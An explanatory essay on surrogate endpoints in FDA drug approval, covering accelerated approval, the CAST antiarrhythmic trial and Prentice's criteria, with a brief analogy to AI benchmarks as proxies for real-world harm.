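# Surrogate endpoints in drug approval and what they imply for AI benchmarks

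## What is a surrogate endpoint, and why do regulators accept one?

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the result patients care about. A trial of a blood-pressure drug usually measures blood pressure, although people take the drug to avoid a stroke. Regulators have relied on surrogates for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 45 percent of its new drugs on a surrogate between 2010 and 2012, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. The practice has brought some patients good drugs years early, but it has also put drugs on the market that did nothing for patients or harmed them. Companies and governments now judge artificial intelligence (AI) models largely by test scores, which are also proxies for what they care about, and medicine has a much longer record of what happens when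 a decision rests on a proxy.

### Outcomes, biomarkers and surrogates

The standard US definitions come from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A clinical outcome "describes or reflects how an individual feels, functions or survives". Examples include having a stroke and being able to climb the stairs without stopping for breath. A biomarker is a measured sign of a biological process, healthy or diseased, or of the body's response to a treatment. When someone has a fever, how ill they feel is a clinical outcome, and their body temperature is a biomarker.

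A biomarker becomes a surrogate endpoint when researchers use it to judge whether a drug works in a trial. Blood pressure can serve as a surrogate endpoint for stroke because many trials, with many different drugs, have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers) prevents strokes.

Most biomarkers cannot serve as surrogate endpoints. The FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), uses fever to explain why. Temperature rises and falls with an infection, so it is a good sign of how sick a patient is. But a fever-reducing drug can lower the temperature without affecting the infection, so the drop doesn't show whether the drug is treating the disease. Statisticians have built formal tests to distinguish biomarkers that only track an illness from those that also show whether a treatment works.

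### How the FDA grades surrogates

The FDA sorts surrogates by the strength of the evidence behind them. The strongest category is validated surrogates. Researchers understand the mechanism that links these surrogates to the outcome, and in most cases several randomised trials have shown that a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. A drug can receive ordinary approval, which the FDA calls "traditional", based on a validated surrogate, and the company doesn't have to run another study to prove the benefit. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) lists LDL cholesterol as a surrogate for heart attacks and similar events, uric acid for the symptoms of gout, and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, for some complications of diabetes.

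A surrogate is validated for a particular benefit. For HbA1c, the benefit on the list is less damage to small blood vessels, such as those of the eyes and kidneys, not fewer heart attacks. Similarly, the FDA observed as early as 1992 that lowering blood pressure had predicted the effect on stroke better than the effect on coronary artery disease.

Surrogates that are "reasonably likely" to predict benefit rank below these. They are supported by strong biological or epidemiological evidence, but there is too little clinical data to validate them. In tuberculosis, the FDA has accepted a change in sputum cultures from positive to negative as reasonably likely to predict that the infection will clear. In sickle cell disease, it has accepted a rise in haemoglobin of more than 1 gram per decilitre after 24 weeks as reasonably likely to predict how patients will feel or function. Such surrogates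 can support only accelerated approval, the US pathway for serious conditions, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial to verify that patients benefit.

A candidate surrogate is one that researchers are still evaluating. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints*, by FDA staff members Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak (2022), explains that no company can win approval on a candidate surrogate. It also describes the public table in which the agency lists the surrogates it accepts and the type of approval each can support. The FDA updates the table every six months, and it can move a surrogate from the accelerated column to the traditional one as evidence builds up, or remove it if new evidence undermines it. Outsiders have complained that the table does not show how strong the evidence is for any of the surrogates. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation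 of American Scientists, makes this criticism and puts the number of listed surrogates at over 200.

### What a surrogate saves, and what it costs

Regulators accept surrogates mainly because outcomes take a long time to appear and are rare in any one year. The calculation below uses invented but plausible figures for high blood pressure to show roughly how much a surrogate saves.

Suppose that one patient in a hundred has a stroke each year, and that a new drug prevents a quarter of those strokes. Over five years about 5 percent of patients on placebo will have a stroke, against 3.75 percent of patients on the drug. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

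n = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who have a stroke in each group. The constant 10.5 gives the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect of this size, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if the drug does nothing. The answer is about 5,600 patients per group, so the company has to follow some 11,200 people for five years. Stopping after one year does not help. Only 1 percent and 0.75 percent of patients would have had a stroke by then, and the trial would need about 29,000 people in each group to tell those figures apart.

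Suppose the trial measures blood pressure instead, and the drug lowers systolic pressure by 10 points more than placebo does. If individual patients' changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the matching formula is n = 10.5 × 2 × (15 ÷ 10)², which gives 48 patients per group. The trial needs fewer than a hundred people and perhaps twelve weeks.

The short trial doesn't show whether the drug prevents strokes, and it reveals little about side effects. If the drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient per thousand per year, the chance of even one case among the 48 people who take it for twelve weeks is roughly one in ninety. The five-year trial would produce about 28 cases. Companies do enrol more patients than the minimum, partly to look for side effects, but the difference in scale remains. The FDA acknowledges that patients may run risks for a drug that turns out not to help them,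 and that doctors know less about rare or delayed harms when the drug goes on sale.

Surrogates also help when an effective treatment already exists. Giving half the patients in a long trial a placebo would then be unethical, and comparing two working drugs on strokes or deaths takes even more people. Faster trials may also attract investment. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants more and faster trials, cites a 2015 estimate that each year cut from the time it takes to bring a cancer drug to market raises research spending by 7 to 23 percent. On that view, requiring survival data shifts money towards cancers that kill quickly, because those trials finish sooner. This is a good argument for surrogates that work, but when a surrogate is misleading, the same incentive draws money into drugs that change the surrogate and do little else.

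People who test AI models have a similar shortage of direct evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions used to score a model, such as a few hundred chemistry exam questions. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer network, or help a person do it. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well some people do a task with an AI model and how well others do it without one. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what harm will follow. That harm may take years to appear, it may be very rare, and nobody can ethically cause it as a test. A test score is available within days, but like a blood-pressure reading, it matters to the decision only to the extent that it predicts actual harm.

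### How the HIV epidemic produced accelerated approval

The FDA had approved drugs on surrogates long before the AIDS epidemic led it to create a special rule for doing so. In March 1987 the agency approved AZT, the first drug against AIDS, but some patients could not tolerate it and it stopped working for many others. In October 1988 hundreds of demonstrators from the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), a local history from the Washington public broadcaster WETA, lists among their demands an end to placebo trials and faster approval for drugs that had proved safe and ought in theory to work. The demonstrators denied that they were asking the agency to give up on safety or efficacy: "We are simply asking the FDA to do it quicker." In its history of the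 epidemic, the FDA (2018) credits the protest with pushing it towards accelerated approval.

The model for the new rule was the drug ddI (didanosine). David Kessler, who ran the FDA at the time, described the case in his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994). From September 1989, patients who could not join a trial could get ddI while the trials went on, and 26,000 eventually did. In April 1991 the manufacturer, Bristol Myers, applied for approval with results from 170 adults and 98 children in phase I studies, the earliest stage of human testing, which normally shows little about whether a drug works. Better evidence was about a year away, so the FDA took what Kessler called a "highly unorthodox peek" at an unfinished trial that compared ddI with continued AZT. It looked at the patients' CD4 counts, which measure the immune cells that HIV destroys.

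The FDA approved ddI in October 1991, mainly because the counts had risen slightly in patients taking it. It warned the company that the drug would have to come off the market if the expected benefit did not appear. In April 1992 the company produced persuasive evidence of that benefit. The later data also allowed the FDA to recommend a lower, safer dose, which meant that patients had spent some months taking more of the drug than they needed.

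The FDA turned this improvised procedure into a regulation in December 1992. Paul Leber, who headed the agency's work on neurological drugs, had objected that the law required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and that the proposal relied on "the speculations of experts" about surrogates nobody had validated. The trade press reported his letter under the headline *FDA ACCELERATED APPROVAL REG IS INCONSISTENT WITH FD&C ACT*. The agency replied to objections of this kind in the final rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). It argued that the law does not specify any particular endpoint, and that a company would still need well-controlled trials to show that its drug affected the surrogate.

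That reply answers only half of Leber's objection. Good trials can establish that a drug raises CD4 counts, but whether higher counts mean longer lives is a separate question. The FDA conceded that its decision on that question would be "inevitably a matter of judgment", and described two ways the judgment could be wrong. The surrogate might have no causal connection with the outcome, or the drug might bring less benefit and more harm than expected, which only large, long trials would reveal. To address both risks, the rule required the company to run such a trial after approval.

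Some of the activists came to worry that putting a drug on sale early made its trial harder to complete, because patients who could get the drug from a doctor had little reason to accept random assignment. *Access Versus Answers*, by the AIDS campaigners of the Treatment Action Group, argues that a much larger ddI trial could have settled the drug's value within six months instead of the three years it took. Kessler described a 1994 meeting at which activists urged him not to approve HIV drugs too quickly, though they still wanted early access.

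### The pathway, step by step

Congress wrote accelerated approval into law in 1997 and has amended it since, most recently in December 2022. As the FDA now describes it, a drug goes through these stages:

1. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and the drug must offer something that existing treatments do not. A recent case is neladalkib, a drug for advanced lung cancers with an alteration in a gene called ALK. The FDA has granted it accelerated approval for adults who have already had earlier treatment, as The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants an accelerated approval to neladalkib for ALK+ NSCLC* (2026) reports.
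2. The company shows in adequate and well-controlled trials that the drug improves a surrogate which the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict benefit. In cancer this is often the growth or shrinkage of the tumour. The FDA will sometimes accept an early clinical result instead, such as short-term relief in a chronic disease.
3. The FDA approves the drug, and doctors can prescribe it like any other. The label has to describe the uncertainty about its benefit. By the day of approval the agency must also set the terms of the confirmatory trial, which may include a target date for finishing it.
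4. The company runs the confirmatory trial, which generally measures a clinical outcome in patients with the same disease, and reports on its progress about every 180 days. Since the 2022 amendments the FDA can insist that this trial be under way before it grants approval.
5. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA lifts the requirement, and the drug converts to traditional approval. If the trial fails, or the company drags its feet, the agency may withdraw the approval through an expedited procedure. The law does not oblige it to.

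The FDA used the accelerated approval pathway 278 times between 1992 and 2021, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). Its use has shifted from HIV toward cancer. HIV accounted for 16 of the first 40 approvals, according to *Recent Trends in Medicaid Spending and Use of Drugs*, while cancer accounted for 28 of 30 in 2020.

Only one of the three best-known cases of a misleading surrogate involved accelerated approval, which openly rests on weaker evidence. The heart-rhythm drugs encainide and flecainide received ordinary approval in the mid-1980s, before the accelerated pathway existed, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone received ordinary approval in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Specialists regarded both surrogates as sound at the time. In June 2021, the FDA granted accelerated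 approval to aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because the drug removed a protein called amyloid from the brain.

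## Why did drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increase deaths?

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle. In the months that follow, many survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart (the ventricles) and interrupt the normal rhythm. Most people barely notice them, but cardiologists in the early 1980s saw them as a warning of sudden death. Their case for treating them went roughly like this:

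1. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly than survivors with few.
2. Encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats.
3. Giving these drugs to survivors with frequent extra beats will therefore prevent some sudden deaths.

Both premises were true. The cardiologist James Maloney explained in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) that large studies had linked frequent extra beats to a higher risk of death, regardless of how well the patient's heart pumped. But the conclusion follows only if the extra beats help cause the deaths and the drugs do no serious harm of their own. If a badly scarred heart produces both the extra beats and the sudden death, suppressing the extra beats will not save the patient.

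When researchers first pooled the trials of rhythm drugs in 1983, they found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. Beta blockers, a different group of heart drugs, did reduce deaths after a heart attack, although they had little effect on the extra beats.

The British cardiologist John Hampton had a more direct warning but failed to recognize it, as he admitted in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015). In 1980 his team gave lorcainide, a close relative of encainide and flecainide, to 48 patients who had just had a heart attack, and a placebo to 47 others. The drug reduced serious rhythm disturbances, but nine patients on lorcainide died, compared with one on placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in fifty such trials. The team attributed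 the difference to chance because they had not set out to measure deaths and the overall death rate was about what they expected. Several journals rejected the paper, and it was not published until 1993.

### What the FDA approved and what doctors prescribed

The FDA approved flecainide (Tambocor) in 1985 and encainide (Enkaid) in December 1986. Both labels covered life-threatening rhythm disturbances, as well as frequent extra beats and short runs of rapid beats in patients with symptoms. Neither label covered patients without symptoms.

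Prescriptions for the two drugs rose from 586,000 in 1987 to 790,000 in 1988, and by April 1989 about 200,000 Americans were taking one of them, according to the trade newsletter the Pink Sheet, in *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor will be indicated only for life-threatening arrhythmias*. Robert Temple, who ran the FDA office that reviewed the drugs, said that only a small part of this use was for life-threatening conditions. Some of the rest was still FDA-approved because the patients had symptoms, but Maloney also described widespread unapproved use for harmless extra beats and for disorders of the upper chambers of the heart. The prescription figures do not separate these groups, so nobody can say exactly how much of the prescribing was unapproved.

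Marketing encouraged the wider use. According to documents from a 1991 congressional hearing, reported by the Pink Sheet, an FDA medical officer called Bristol-Myers' launch brochure for Enkaid "totally unbalanced and unacceptable". FDA staff told the company that the agency could seize the drug over the brochure but probably wouldn't, and the campaign went ahead with few changes. Temple told the hearing that the FDA's difficulty was that it had approved the use the company was overemphasising.

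### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had already paid for a pilot study of about 500 patients, which was too small to show any effect on deaths. In June 1987 it began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which compared encainide, flecainide and moricizine with placebo. It planned to enrol 4,400 patients and finish no earlier than 1992.

Patients could join the trial if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra ventricular beats an hour, and had a reduced ejection fraction. This is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pushes out with each beat, usually above 55 percent in a healthy person. The NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* gives the upper limit as 55 percent for patients within 90 days of their heart attack and 40 percent for the others. Patients had mild symptoms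 or none, because the investigators excluded anyone whose rhythm disturbance caused severe symptoms such as fainting. The average patient was 61, and 18 percent were women, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

In a run-in phase before randomisation, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. A patient went on to the main trial only if a drug removed at least 80 percent of the extra beats and at least 90 percent of the short runs of rapid beats. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989, 1,727 passed. The investigators then randomly assigned them to active drug or placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

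The CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gave results after an average of ten months. The final analysis of encainide and flecainide appeared in the same journal in 1991, and NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) summarised it. The table combines the results for both drugs. The relative risk is the death rate on the drugs divided by the rate on placebo.

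| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1989 report: patients** | 730 | 725 | |
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |
| **1991 report: patients** | 755 | 743 | |
| Death from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) | 2.6 |
| Death from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) | 2.4 |

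On the 1991 figures, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them for ten months. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were few deaths. In the 1989 report, the 95 percent confidence interval for death from any cause runs from 1.6 to 4.5 times the placebo rate, so even the low end is a large increase. The evidence against flecainide alone is weaker. The drug's current US label, in PrescriberPoint's *Flecainide Acetate Prescribing Information*, reports deaths or cardiac arrests in 16 of 315 patients on flecainide and 7 of 309 on placebo, a difference that chance would produce about one time in sixteen.

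An independent safety board saw the interim results on 11 April 1989. On 20 April the investigators were told to stop giving the two drugs, because continuing would have exposed patients to a risk of death with no apparent compensating benefit. J. Thomas Bigger, who chaired the trial's steering committee, said he was "truly stunned and shocked" (Los Angeles Times, *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*). Within days, the FDA removed the milder rhythm disturbances from the approved uses on both drugs' labels.

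### Why the run-in matters

Every patient in the main trial had already responded to the drugs during the run-in, so the drugs' failure to save lives cannot be explained by too few patients responding. In a trial that measured only extra beats, every patient would have counted as a success. This is the clearest known case of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes outcomes worse.

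Random assignment after the run-in was just as important. Patients whose extra beats respond easily to a drug tend to be healthier already, as *The healthy responder phenomenon in non-randomized clinical trials* (Hallstrom, Greene and Huther, 1991) describes. In CAST, only 3.9 percent of the placebo patients died within a year, which *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) describes as low compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors. Without a placebo group, doctors could easily have mistaken the 7.7 percent death rate on the drugs for the ordinary risk after a heart attack.

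That helps to explain why nobody had noticed the danger. Pratt and Moye (1990) pointed out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the manufacturers had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs, with no sign of an effect this serious. Doctors also had little warning from patients' symptoms. In the trial's final analysis, patients on the drugs had no more fainting, heart failure, angina or non-fatal rhythm problems than patients on placebo. Doctors expected any harm from rhythm drugs to appear soon after a patient started them, but the extra deaths in CAST were spread over the whole trial.

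CAST shows that suppressing extra heartbeats with these drugs increases deaths, but it cannot show whether suppression itself has no benefit or has a small one that the drugs' other effects outweigh. A doctor doesn't need to know which is true to decide whether to prescribe them.

### Was it ethical to give patients a placebo?

Anyone who accepted the argument for the drugs had a serious objection to CAST. During the run-in, the investigators identified patients whose extra beats were controlled by a drug, then took the drug away from half of them. If the extra beats were killing people, some patients in the placebo group would die because they had lost the drug.

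But the objection assumes that the drugs saved lives, which is what CAST was testing. By 1987 doctors had good evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but none that they saved lives. They also knew that rhythm drugs could be dangerous. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985), a survey of 65 university cardiologists, 98 percent said they had seen such drugs make a patient's rhythm worse. The investigators also excluded patients with dangerous rhythm disturbances, for whom a placebo would have been much harder to defend. The placebo turned out to be safer than the drugs. Patients outside the trial had no safety board, and many kept taking the drugs until the results came out.

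### Moricizine and other rhythm drugs

The investigators kept testing moricizine, which had shown no sign of harm by April 1989, in a revised trial called CAST-II. In the original trial, every patient took an active drug during the run-in phase before randomisation, so the main results left out anyone whom a drug killed in the first days. CAST-II included a placebo group from the start of the run-in.

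The change exposed a danger that the first design would have hidden. More patients died on moricizine than on placebo in the first two weeks, and the trial was stopped early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Greene, Roden and colleagues, 1992) says the trial was also stopped because the drug had little chance of showing a long-term benefit. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died of arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). That difference could easily be due to chance.

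Makers of other rhythm drugs responded to CAST with letters to doctors recommending their own products for the same patients. Members of the FDA's advisory committee on heart drugs complained about these letters in October 1989, as the Pink Sheet reported in *Lilly Decabid and Knoll Rythmol use should be limited to life-threatening arrhythmias*. The committee recommended that the labels of older rhythm drugs state that no drug of this kind had been shown to reduce deaths. It also voted seven to three against using indecainide, a similar drug, for milder rhythm disturbances, a use it had unanimously backed eleven months earlier. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Bristol-Myers halted a trial of d-sotalol, a rhythm drug that works differently, in 1994 after 54 of 1,373 heart attack patients on the drug had died, compared with 28 of 1,389 on placebo.

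### How the drugs may have killed

The 1991 analysis concluded that the mechanism was unknown, but the pattern of deaths offers some clues. Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signal that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. This may do little harm in healthy muscle, but where the blood supply is poor or scar tissue blocks the way, a slowed signal can circle back and set off the muscle again, starting a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm. Maloney suggested in 1989 that the drugs might make such a rhythm more likely during a temporary loss of blood supply. This would fit with deaths spread over many months, since such losses can happen at any time.

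*Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, by Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues, found that the drugs increased deaths and cardiac arrests in patients who had had a non-Q-wave heart attack. This type of heart attack usually leaves more living muscle at risk of losing its blood supply. A 2025 review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, also attributes the deaths to poor blood supply and scarring. It notes that only 19 percent of CAST patients had had a procedure to widen a blocked artery, and another 19 percent had had a bypass operation.

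Seventeen patients on the drugs died of heart problems other than disturbed rhythm, compared with five on placebo. Most of these deaths followed a new heart attack that left the heart too weak to maintain blood pressure. Non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups. The drugs also weaken the heart's pumping, so they may have made new heart attacks deadlier without making them more frequent. Counting extra beats on a heart monitor would not predict either this harm or fatal rhythm disturbances.

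### How many people died?

Published estimates range from a few thousand deaths in total to tens of thousands a year. The low figure comes from the 1991 congressional hearing, where subcommittee chairman Ted Weiss cited an estimate that up to 3,000 patients with milder rhythm disturbances had died while taking the drugs. That estimate was based on an informal survey of cardiologists, who could not have known which of those patients would have died anyway. The subtitle of Thomas Moore's *Deadly Medicine* (1995) refers to "tens of thousands" of deaths, and *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands a year.

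A rough calculation shows how such high figures can arise. In the 1989 report, the death rate on the drugs was 4.6 percentage points higher than on placebo. If all 200,000 users had faced the same added risk, the drugs would have killed about 9,300 of them in ten months. The trial's confidence interval gives a range of roughly 3,600 to 21,000. But many users had never had a heart attack, and CAST did not measure the risk for such people. If only a quarter of users resembled the trial's patients and the rest were not harmed, the central estimate falls to about 2,300.

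Anderson, Pratt and colleagues tested the high estimates against national statistics in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997). They reasoned that thousands of extra deaths a year should cause a bump in the death rate from coronary artery disease while sales were high. They found none. The rate fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales were near their peak, and 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. They concluded that the data ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. Pratt had chaired the FDA's advisory committee on heart drugs in 1989, so he was not a detached observer, but the death rates are public.

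This method could miss deaths from encainide and flecainide if patients switched to them from older drugs that were also killing people, because the national death rate would then barely have changed. Many patients do seem to have switched from older drugs such as quinidine, since total sales of this broad family of rhythm drugs did not rise when the two new ones arrived. A few thousand deaths from encainide and flecainide would fit both CAST and the national figures, but tens of thousands a year from those two drugs alone would not. The highest estimates could still be right if they cover every rhythm drug in use at the time, but in 1989 nobody had tested the older ones against placebo in a trial like CAST.

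## When does a surrogate predict the outcome that matters?

The case for encainide and flecainide began with a real correlation. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) report that patients with ventricular rhythm disturbances had almost four times the risk of death from heart problems. But this correlation compares different patients, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how the same patient would fare with and without the drug. Fleming and DeMets warn that a correlate of an outcome is not necessarily a valid surrogate for it.

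### How a surrogate can mislead

Fleming and DeMets sorted surrogate failures by cause. In the simplest case, the surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, but raising HDL has not reliably prevented them (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025, *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*). Most likely, high HDL accompanies good health but does little to produce it. Prostate biopsies raise a similar problem. About 30 percent of men over 50 have some prostate cancer without symptoms, but only 9 percent develop clinical disease and fewer than 3 percent die of it. A drug that reduced positive biopsies might be preventing only cancers that would never have caused harm.

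A disease can also cause harm in several ways, only one of which the drug blocks. Suppose that high blood pressure causes half the deaths from some disease and an unrelated process causes the other half, and that a drug returns every patient's blood pressure to normal. The drug would look like a cure if judged by the surrogate, blood pressure, but half the deaths would continue.

The opposite mistake is to reject a good drug because it works in a way that the surrogate does not reflect. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder, white blood cells cannot kill certain bacteria. Interferon gamma reduced serious infections in these patients, although their cells' ability to kill bacteria hardly changed in laboratory tests. Fleming and DeMets list this case among the failures of surrogates, because a trial that had measured only the cells would have missed the benefit.

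They gave most weight to a fourth possibility, that the drug affects patients in ways unrelated to the disease. Their examples come mostly from cardiology:

- In six trials of patients with atrial fibrillation, quinidine doubled the share who still had a normal rhythm after a year, from 25 to 50 percent. It also raised mortality from 0.8 to 2.9 percent.
- Milrinone improved the heart's output in patients with heart failure and allowed them to exercise more. In a placebo-controlled trial, 29 percent of patients on milrinone died, compared with 23 percent on placebo.
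- Fifty trials of diets and drugs lowered cholesterol by an average of 10 percent. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total deaths rose by 1 percent.

Even a surrogate on the only causal path to the outcome can mislead if the drug's effect on it is too small or too brief. Fleming and DeMets worried that this would happen with protease inhibitors, then a new kind of HIV drug, because the fall in the amount of virus in the blood did not last. The worry proved misplaced, since protease inhibitors combined with other drugs sharply reduced deaths from AIDS. Ayupova and colleagues now cite the amount of virus in the blood as a reliable predictor of how HIV infection progresses. Fleming and DeMets collected only failures in their 1996 article, so it cannot show how common failure is, and they called their explanations of particular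 cases speculation.

### The surrogate paradox in numbers

An invented example that resembles CAST shows how deaths can rise while a surrogate improves. Suppose that, without the drug's side effects, 3 percent of patients whose extra heartbeats subside die each year, compared with 6 percent of other patients. The extra beats subside in 20 percent of patients on placebo and 80 percent of patients on the drug. The drug also adds 5 percentage points to the annual risk of death for everyone who takes it, for instance by slowing the electrical signal in scarred heart muscle.

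| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with beats suppressed | 20% | 80% |
| Yearly deaths if suppressed | 3% | 8% |
| Yearly deaths if not suppressed | 6% | 11% |
| **Yearly deaths, all patients** | **5.4%** | **8.6%** |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the two rows above it. On placebo it is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4 percent, and on the drug it is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 11 = 8.6 percent. A researcher who saw only the suppression figures would apply the placebo group's death rates to the drug group and predict 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 percent. They would expect the drug to prevent a third of the deaths, but it increases them by 59 percent.

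Suppression itself helps in this example. Within each group, the death rate is 3 percentage points lower among patients whose beats are suppressed. The drug suppresses the beats of an extra 60 percent of patients, which lowers the death rate by 1.8 points, but its other effect raises the rate by 5 points. The drug would be harmful overall if that other effect added any more than 1.8 points.

Combining the two groups removes the correlation. If each group has 1,000 patients, 70 of the 1,000 patients with suppressed beats die, as do 70 of the other 1,000.

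*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. Patients with better surrogate values must have better outcomes. The treatment must shift the surrogate in the right direction across its whole range. And among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the treatment must do at least as well as those on the control. The invented drug fails only the last condition, because among patients with suppressed beats, 8 percent of those on the drug die, compared with 3 percent of those on placebo. A company can check the first condition with old data and the second with a short trial, but it has to count deaths on the new drug to check the third.

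The paradox can arise even when the drug has no harmful side effect. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) traces this version to unmeasured factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose that suppressing extra beats lowers the risk of death by 2 points in 70 percent of patients and raises it by 3 points in the other 30 percent. Suppression would then lower the risk by half a point on average. But a drug that suppresses extra beats only in the patients whom suppression harms would raise the overall death rate by 0.9 points. Proof that the surrogate has a beneficial causal effect on average therefore doesn't guarantee that a drug that improves the surrogate will improve the outcome.

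### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). A surrogate passes if it correctly shows whether a treatment affects the outcome at all. This means that a treatment must affect the surrogate if and only if it affects the outcome.

In symbols, let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the clinical outcome. Then f(T | Z) is the distribution of outcomes among patients who receive treatment Z, and f(T) is the distribution among all patients. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write Prentice's definition as

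f(S | Z) = f(S) ⇔ f(T | Z) = f(T)

and list four criteria for checking it:

1. **Effect on the surrogate:** f(S | Z) ≠ f(S). The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. **Effect on the outcome:** f(T | Z) ≠ f(T). The treatment changes the outcome.
3. **Prognosis:** f(T | S) ≠ f(T). Patients with different surrogate values tend to have different outcomes.
4. **Full capture:** f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S). Among patients with the same surrogate value, outcomes do not depend on the treatment.

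Full capture is the demanding one. When it holds, the outcomes in each treatment group follow from the surrogate values alone:

f(T | Z) = ∫ f(T | S) f(S | Z) dS

In this formula, the treatment appears on the right-hand side only in f(S | Z), so it can affect the outcome only by changing the surrogate. The prediction of 3.6 percent deaths in the invented example came from the same formula, with two surrogate values instead of a continuous range. The prediction was wrong because the drug also affected the outcome in a way that didn't involve the surrogate.

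Prentice used breast cancer screening to show how strict the requirement of full capture is. Researchers wanted to judge screening programmes by the number of women diagnosed with advanced cancer, without waiting for deaths. For that to work, screened and unscreened women must have the same risk of dying of breast cancer, both among those without an advanced diagnosis and among those with one. The first condition requires a definition of "advanced" broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. The second requires a narrow definition, because a broad one would include early tumours that screening makes easier to cure. A definition that meets one condition may well fail the other.

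### Why the criteria are hard to verify

A surrogate fully captures a treatment's effect only if the treatment has exactly zero effect on the outcome among patients with the same surrogate value. A trial cannot prove this, because a trial that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one.

In 1992 Freedman and colleagues suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains. Their "proportion explained" is

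PE = 1 − βₛ ÷ β

where β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and βₛ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. A perfect surrogate leaves no remaining effect, so PE equals 1. But the figure is not really a proportion. In the invented example, the drug raises deaths by 3.2 points overall and by 5 points among patients with the same surrogate value, so PE is minus 56 percent. Real data produce equally odd results. Buyse and colleagues calculated 134 percent for a surrogate in ovarian cancer. For one in an eye disease they got 61 percent, with a confidence interval from minus 19 to 141 percent.

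The criteria also require a trial that has already shown an effect on the outcome, and by then the surrogate isn't needed to judge that drug. Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-Analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, note that the proportion explained supports only very weak conclusions unless the effect on the outcome is about four times its standard error. Few trials reach that ratio, because investigators usually stop a trial before the evidence is that strong.

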